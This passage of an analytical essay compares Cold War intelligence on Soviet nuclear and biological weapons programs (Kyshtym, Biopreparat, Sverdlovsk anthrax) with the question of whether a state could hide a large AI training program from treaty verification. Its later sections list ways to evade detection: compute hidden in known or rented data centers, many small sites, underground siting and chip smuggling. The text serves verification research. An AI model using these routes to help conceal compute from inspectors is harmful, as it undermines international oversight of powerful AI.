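The group disagreed with Medvedev even more about quantities. He had calculated that one lake contained a billion curies of strontium-90, assuming that everything in the surrounding land had drained into it and stayed there. Auerbach's estimate was at least a thousand times lower. Standard fission data support him. A reactor produces about three curies of strontium-90 per megawatt-day. The Soviet production reactors had a total power of roughly 800 megawatts in the mid-1950s, so they would have needed about a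 thousand years to make a billion curies.

In 1979 Auerbach still listed several possible accidents, including a burst of nuclear fission during waste processing and a hydrogen explosion in a tank. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1980), in *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, dated the release to the winter of 1957 to 1958. They now thought a chemical explosion of high-level waste was the most likely cause, as The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* reported. They estimated that 25 to 100 square kilometres were highly contaminated and that the total contaminated area could exceed 1,000 square kilometres. The figure published in 1989 was almost exactly 1,000, whereas Medvedev had suggested more than a thousand square miles, about two and a half times as much.

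Soran and Stillman, two specialists at Los Alamos, argued in 1982 that there had been no waste accident, only years of careless operation. They pointed out that the Techa was about a thousandth the size of the river that cooled the American reactors at Hanford, so radioactive water would have done far more damage in the Techa. They also thought that acid fumes from the chemical plant had killed the vegetation and that officials had burned the houses to keep farmers from returning to a polluted river. They even considered a chemical explosion in a dried-out waste pond as an explanation for the stories of red dust.

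They were right that the river was badly polluted, but they used the pollution to explain away a second disaster. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) concludes from Soviet records released later that Medvedev was much closer to the truth. He may still have been wrong about the deaths. An American technical report, *Search of the Russian scientific literature*, found no sign of mass casualties in Soviet medical journals, only the usual workplace and medical radiation overdoses. This is weak evidence because censors could have kept such cases out of print, but nobody has documented the hundreds of immediate deaths the rumours described.

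### Why the agency kept quiet

The release of the file in 1977 started an argument about why the CIA had said nothing for almost 20 years. By the end of November, the accusation had reached New Zealand, where The Press published *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* (1977). Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner who had founded Critical Mass, suggested that the agency did not want to alarm Americans who lived near nuclear plants. The suspicion was understandable, since Washington would normally have been glad to publicise a Soviet disaster.

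One internal document partly supports him. In October 1978 a panel of advisers suggested publishing an unclassified account to end exaggerated stories. CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), the reply to the agency's director, advised against it. It warned that the CIA could get caught in the middle of the "intense debate" in the United States over nuclear power and waste storage. It also called an explosion in a waste store "scientifically incredible" and referred to the event as a reactor accident.

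The memorandum shows that domestic politics influenced the decision in 1978, but it does not explain the silence of the 1950s and 1960s, when nuclear power was much less controversial. Ordinary secrecy is enough to explain that silence. The CIA rarely published raw reports from its sources, and these reports disagreed about the accident's date and cause. The officials who dismissed Medvedev's account held to a wrong explanation after he had published a better one, but the memorandum suggests that they believed it and were not hiding the truth.

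### A weapons program inside a drug industry

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but has no inspection system. Over the next two years Soviet leaders secretly expanded their program and gave much of the new work to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines, antibiotics and other medical products. Its secret designation was Post Box A-1063.

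A biological weapons plant needs neither the cooling water nor the huge power supply that had helped expose the nuclear cities. The tanks used to grow anthrax bacteria are much like those drug companies use to make antibiotics, and vaccine makers also have good reason to want sealed rooms, filtered air and guards. Biopreparat's institutes also did real civilian work. A microbiologist who knew how to dry bacteria into a fine powder could plausibly be working on a vaccine or a pesticide.

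The biological weapons program also had no equivalent of the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld, because a plant can grow bacteria from a single vial and does not need a steady supply of some rare material. It can also make its product shortly before a war instead of storing it for years. Very little is needed. A gram of anthrax can contain about a trillion spores, and a common estimate of the dose that would kill half the people who inhaled it is around 10,000. In theory, that gram contains 100 million such doses, although nearly all the spores in a real cloud would not be inhaled.

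Western agencies had suspicions long before 1989. They had watched Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, where the army tested germ weapons in the open air, and suspected several military laboratories. In 1975 the American press named plants at Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Omutninsk as possible violations of the treaty. From 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused Moscow of keeping an offensive program. But the agencies had concentrated mainly on the armed forces and greatly underestimated the civilian side of the program.

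### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of over a million, began dying of anthrax. That October a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published a vague report of a germ accident, and in March 1980 the American government asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. American intelligence thought anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the south of the city.

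Some evidence fit the meat explanation. Anthrax was common among livestock in the Urals, and people can catch it by eating infected meat. New cases appeared for about six weeks, whereas many experts expected a single cloud of spores to make its victims ill within days. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States and presented details of 96 patients, all with anthrax of the gut or skin. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the CIA on the outbreak, found their account plausible but wanted to investigate at the site.

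Meselson was able to investigate in Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief there in 1979, blamed the military for the outbreak. Meselson's team arrived the next month and returned in 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden their notes and tissue samples from 42 cases. The worst damage was in the lymph nodes of the chest. Inhaled spores travel from the lungs to these nodes, so the victims had breathed the anthrax in.

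The team then used a list of the dead to find families and ask where each victim had lived and worked. The homes were fairly scattered, but during working hours most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther out along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in six villages, the most distant about 50 kilometres away.

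The date of exposure came from weather records, which showed that the wind had blown along this line during the day on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Several victims who normally spent their days elsewhere had started a military reserve course inside the strip that Monday. Contaminated meat could hardly explain why infection depended on where people were on a single day. The late cases also fit a single airborne exposure better than they had seemed to, because experiments on monkeys had shown that inhaled spores can lie dormant for weeks.

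Meselson and his colleagues published these findings in *Science* in 1994. They counted at least 66 deaths and estimated that the cloud had contained between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores. The study established where the anthrax had come from and how people had caught it, but not what had gone wrong in the laboratory. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and forgotten to replace it. He had heard this from colleagues, and he dated the accident to the last Friday in March, a date that does not fit the wind direction.

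### Pasechnik, the inspectors and Alibek

In October 1989, four months after Moscow admitted the Kyshtym accident, Vladimir Pasechnik contacted the British embassy during a business trip to Paris. He directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad with several hundred employees. In London he told British intelligence that much of Biopreparat's civilian work was a cover, and that its scientists were developing plague bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. His institute had studied how to turn germs into stable powders and spread them from low-flying cruise missiles.

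By some accounts, the program Pasechnik described was ten times as large as Western analysts had thought. They now had names of institutes to ask about and could reexamine old photographs and scientific papers with these in mind. But Pasechnik was a single witness and knew little about the army's own laboratories. In 1990 the British and American governments privately confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who eventually agreed to let their experts visit.

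In January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat institutes, including Pasechnik's. The hosts had had months to prepare, and used up time with long speeches and meals. Much of the equipment was idle or gone. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors found large fermenters and a heavy steel chamber suited to testing germ bombs on animals. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer, noticed dents in the chamber that looked like explosion marks, but the hosts blamed clumsy workmen. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, an employee told David Kelly, another British expert, that the staff were working with smallpox virus. International arrangements allowed only two laboratories to keep the virus, one in Moscow and one in Atlanta.

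The visitors left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth, but they had not found a weapon, and the Soviets could offer a peaceful explanation for almost everything they had seen. A fermenter can make medicine just as well, and a chamber that can withstand explosions is suspicious but does not prove that anyone meant to use the test results in a war.

Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, was one of the Soviet officials who had managed the visits. In December 1991 he joined a return visit to former American biological weapons sites and saw that they had been out of use for years, although his superiors had always justified their work by pointing to a secret American program. He resigned soon after and emigrated to the United States in 1992.

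Because of his rank, Alibek could describe the whole organisation. He later testified that about 60,000 people had worked in the Soviet program, more than 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. He had directed a plant beside a civilian factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. By his account, it could have made 300 tons of anthrax in about ten months once Moscow gave the order. In peacetime it made only test batches, so satellite images would not have shown it running near full capacity.

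Some of his claims are better supported than others. In 1995 the government of independent Kazakhstan let American officials into Stepnogorsk, where they saw a row of fermenters that could each hold 20,000 litres, which supports his description of the plant's size. Other scientists have strongly doubted his suggestion that Soviet researchers combined smallpox with the Ebola virus, and nobody has produced independent evidence for it. His staff numbers also come largely from memory.

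Yeltsin banned the offensive program in April 1992, and that September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on visits to each other's sites. Talks on how to carry out the visits broke down within a few years. Foreign inspectors never entered the army's main biological laboratories at Zagorsk, Kirov and Sverdlovsk (Compound 19).

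## Could a state hide a large AI program? The argument up to 2026

The Soviet Union could hide much of its biological weapons program inside a drug industry because both used the same equipment. A government that wanted to develop advanced AI in secret would have similar cover, since it would need the same computers that run ordinary commercial services. This matters because several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the most powerful AI, and such an agreement would be worth little if one side could secretly break it.

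Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialized chips in large data centers, usually for weeks or months. Analysts often measure a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of power.

### Electricity

The largest AI sites use about as much electricity as the Soviet enrichment plant at Verkh-Neivinsk, whose supply Charles Reeves of the CIA estimated at 1,000 megawatts. The research group Epoch AI tracks AI sites in a similar way. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing equipment at New Carlisle, a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Colossus 2 in Tennessee could draw 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene,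 Texas, could draw 824.

These figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which add roughly 20 percent at an Amazon site. They also give capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically use only 60 to 80 percent of it on average. For New Carlisle, average use would therefore be:

1,037 × 1.2 × (0.6 to 0.8) ≈ 750 to 1,000 megawatts

Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Reeves worked to a margin of 15 percent, but he spent months on one region, while Epoch AI tracks about a hundred sites.

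An analyst who knows a site's power supply still has to work out how much computing it supports, just as the CIA had to work out how efficiently Soviet plants enriched uranium. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts for each. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this at 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and needs only 0.8 kilowatts for each. Assuming the same efficiency at Horinger would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5. The difference comes partly from Horinger's Huawei chips and partly from its empty rack space.

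Electricity records could help to find a hidden site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, points out that a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But cryptocurrency mines have the same flat pattern, and American officials have identified 137 of them in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. Outsiders would also need the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding a data center would be unlikely to allow. The government could even put the computers in an old aluminium smelter, where the power lines would not look suspicious.

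### Heat and construction

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is usually the easiest part to recognise from above. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Chance of recognising it by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large installations | High |
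| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Low |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Almost none |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of towers beside a building that small would therefore look odd.

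The 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from a single test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built software to recognise data centers in satellite images. It identified every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But searching a whole country is harder than recognising a data center in a picture. If software examined a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have a thousand false leads to check.

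Epoch AI counts fans and cooling units to estimate a site's power. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. But according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the same approach produced an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

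Construction is also easy to follow once someone knows where to look. At Horinger, crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Coloured smudges over the cooling fans led Epoch AI to infer that the building was running. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan appears in a different position in each colour. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above the first building but none above a second, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

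Satellite images can also show when a company's claims are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements. On 21 April 2025 the developer reported that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel was still incomplete in August.

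The Federation concludes, however, that such images are poorly suited to finding data centers without other leads. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or other databases before it looks for pictures. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. That estimate is weak evidence of how well a hidden site would escape notice, since most of the owners in the database were not hiding anything.

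Thermal cameras can show whether a finished building is working. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt unit that had supposedly started up in October 2025. Its cooling equipment was in place but uniformly cold, so the unit was not running. SatVu (2025) photographed the heat from a large data center in Texas from orbit, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. That site belonged to a bitcoin mining company, which shows that heat reveals little about what the computers are doing.

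### Chips and smugglers

A hidden data center would still need chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to their final location. The Soviet Union found enough uranium in its own territory and in occupied countries, but no state can yet build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Even a partial gap is hard to fill by smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

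Chips that companies have already sold are harder to follow. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China in general and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten suppose that further work could trace most of these, leaving perhaps a million untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

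The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by how much each probably sold, which gave 700,000.

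The first method depends heavily on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based this figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent. Analysts cannot tell from detected cases alone how many went undetected. American analysts faced the same difficulty in judging whether the Soviets had hidden any weapons completely.

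Comparing a company's chip imports with the chips found at its sites can reveal that some are missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's calculation does not rule out that none did.

Even a perfect count would not show where the chips went. Analysts had the same problem with the Bitterfeld calcium until an informant found a bill of lading. Smuggled chips also go to many buyers, most of them presumably ordinary businesses. Published purchase records can sometimes identify a buyer. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of the Chinese military's procurement documents and finds that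 it is acquiring advanced American chips. A secret program would presumably stop publishing such documents.

### Researchers who leave or fall silent

What people would reveal is much harder to quantify. A halt in publishing can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence of a secret AI program, because the leading companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. It would be more noticeable if a group of well-known researchers left their jobs at the same time, but they could instead stay with their employers and do the secret work there.

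People can also reveal things that satellites cannot photograph. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a leaked transcript in which Liang, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, spoke in detail about its computers and how it trained its models. An analyst may learn more from one such leak than from years of pictures of the company's buildings, though someone still has to check whether the speaker was right.

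*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human sources more important because technical collection will become cheap and widely available, but so will disinformation and noise. The Soviet record also supports this conclusion, because outsiders learned most about what happened inside buildings from people who had worked in them. Koopmanschap and Barten include whistleblower programs in their list of methods but note that smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk.

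### The case that a leading program is too large to hide

A government trying to overtake the leading AI companies in secret would have to hide computing capacity on their scale, unless it had much better methods. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It estimates that computing equipment costs about $38 billion per gigawatt. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's present capacity, and one with 100,000 would have about 9 percent.

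*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, relies partly on this argument. In the scenario, which the project recommends, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the two governments would find the existing chips. Most are in data centers the size of small cities, and customer records from Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the others. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of the chips.

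The remainder could still be large. A discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post, quotes the project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the agreement could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Colossus 2 has now. That figure does not allow for the chance that someone would discover the effort later. The percentage is small only because the world is expected to have far more chips by then in the scenario.

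The scenario would let permitted computing grow quickly while limiting research on better methods, so that any hidden stock of chips mattered less and less. Better methods can spread to a secret project more easily than chips can. The researcher Tom Davidson objected that this would pile up "dry tinder", because governments could quickly turn the extra computers to the banned research if the agreement collapsed.

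### Hiding the work inside a known building

A state could avoid most of these difficulties by using known data centers. The same chips can serve customers one month and train a secret model the next, and the building looks the same from above. If the operators of a site like Colossus 2 secretly set aside a tenth of its capacity, they would have nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents without adding power lines or cooling towers. The Soviet Union gained a similar advantage when it put centrifuges into old diffusion halls, though that required new machines.

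Unlike a nuclear test, training an AI model also leaves no debris for a rival to collect. The finished model is a computer file, and its developers can test it without sending anything outside the building. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) notes that a rival cannot test a model its owner has not released. The rival would have to steal the model to find out what it could do.

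Satellite images cannot show who is using a building either. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think such images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from others. Many companies also rent space in shared buildings. According to Lawfare, these buildings make up more than 90 percent of public data centers and hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, and rival companies' computers may stand inches apart in them. Hanso (2025) reports in *More Than Meets the AI* that China alone had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023.

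A state can also use computers in another country. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese customers who have reserved computing capacity in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts, which American law allows. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have tried to get restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Renting makes the users harder to see from space, but the provider may notice them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses this capacity unless it requires providers to check who their customers are.

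### Many small sites, or one underground

A state could also divide a program's chips among sites too small to recognise. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, published by Introl, which sells data center services, describes a Chinese network that links computers in 40 cities. It repeats a claim that the network achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. If training across distant sites works nearly that well, the size of the largest building is a much weaker guide to a country's ability to train a model.

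But more sites mean more chances of discovery. If each of ten sites had an independent 20 percent chance of attracting attention, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Whoever noticed one site might take it for an ordinary commercial site, and would not necessarily learn about the other nine.

Builders could put a data center underground, as the Soviets did with the reactors near Krasnoyarsk. It would still have to shed heat, though far less than a plutonium reactor does. 100 megawatts of waste heat, fully mixed into a river the size of the Yenisey, would warm the water by less than a hundredth of a degree. Digging is harder to disguise than the heat, and Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence services already have ways to detect underground construction.

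An online article, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, points to a military complex of about 1,500 acres under construction in Beijing, with signs of underground work. The complex could hide a secret data center, since people would expect fences and guards at a military site, but the article gives no direct evidence of AI chips there. Similar reasoning once led some American analysts to believe in a beam weapon near Semipalatinsk that did not exist.

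A state might also try to hide data centers underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or pictures would reveal them. The study began because nobody had seriously investigated the question, and it was still unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train the most advanced models.

### How small a hidden program would matter

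Whether a hidden site matters depends on what an agreement bans. Several proposals set a limit on the number of arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed, the time needed to reach a limit would be:

days = limit ÷ (number of chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400)

The table applies this to limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from four proposals.

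| Training limit, in operations | With 10,000 H100-equivalents | With 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.5 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 2 weeks | 1.5 days |
| 10²⁷ (two proposals) | 4 years | 5 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that someone actively hiding a site of either size might succeed, though they think 100,000 would be difficult. If so, outsiders could not reliably enforce the lower limits by looking for buildings. The highest limit would be much easier to enforce, but it would allow much more powerful AI.

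Any fixed limit on computing operations will also become less useful as better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer of them. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen very quickly, though the computing needed to train one may not fall at the same rate. A secret program that only had to match last year's best model might need a much smaller site than one trying to lead the world.

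Plutonium was easier to reason about because the amount needed for a bomb changed much more slowly. Analysts did not have to keep revising how many warheads a given stock could supply.

### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that does not depend on an agreed limit, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with secret cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb data centers. A state that expected this would have little reason to try.

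Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026. This supports the claim that data centers are vulnerable, but Iran already knew where those buildings were.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals may not see each other's research well enough, so they could miss an advance that gives one country dominance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack without cause. American intelligence made both kinds of mistake about the Soviet Union, first about when it would have an atomic bomb and later about a supposed beam weapon.

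The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest here. Two nuclear powers can deter each other without knowing what is happening in each other's laboratories, provided each has weapons that would survive an attack. Under MAIM, a state has to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds, when the evidence is poorest. The Americans found out about the first Soviet bomb within weeks of the test, but learning of an AI breakthrough after it happened would be too late to prevent the kind that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

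Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would accept a rival turning an AI lead into permanent dominance. They argue that capable states would threaten sabotage in any case, so governments should adopt measures that make the situation more stable. This is a strong argument for preparing for such threats, but it does not solve the problem of seeing the rival's project. The measures most likely to help would give each side a better view of the other's data centers.

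### What inspectors could settle

The strongest argument for agreed inspection is that only someone inside a data center can find out what its computers are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes several layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Inspectors would visit suspicious sites, and cameras would show whether anyone removed chips. Suppliers' sales records for other specialised equipment could expose hidden data centers. Inspectors could also find a hidden room full of computers by comparing a data center with its design, a method borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear plants.

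Inspectors could also have operators repeat part of a declared training run and check whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, they could shut off the power. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would make monitored sites reliable even under a strict limit. They worry mainly about undeclared sites. Unless inspectors could find these, they would see only the computers that a government chose to show them. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones mainly when the agreement began.

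The nuclear record also shows how hard it can be to agree on inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) opens with the dispute in early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismic stations could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. It reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer allowed underground tests to continue.

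No number of visits could have proved there were no secret tests, and no AI agreement could offer that kind of proof either. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns against designing verification around the worst case. He also stresses how much depends on definitions, which in AI would include what counts as a training run or an AI chip. He advises starting the technical work before governments seem ready to negotiate and proposes an exchange between verification experts.
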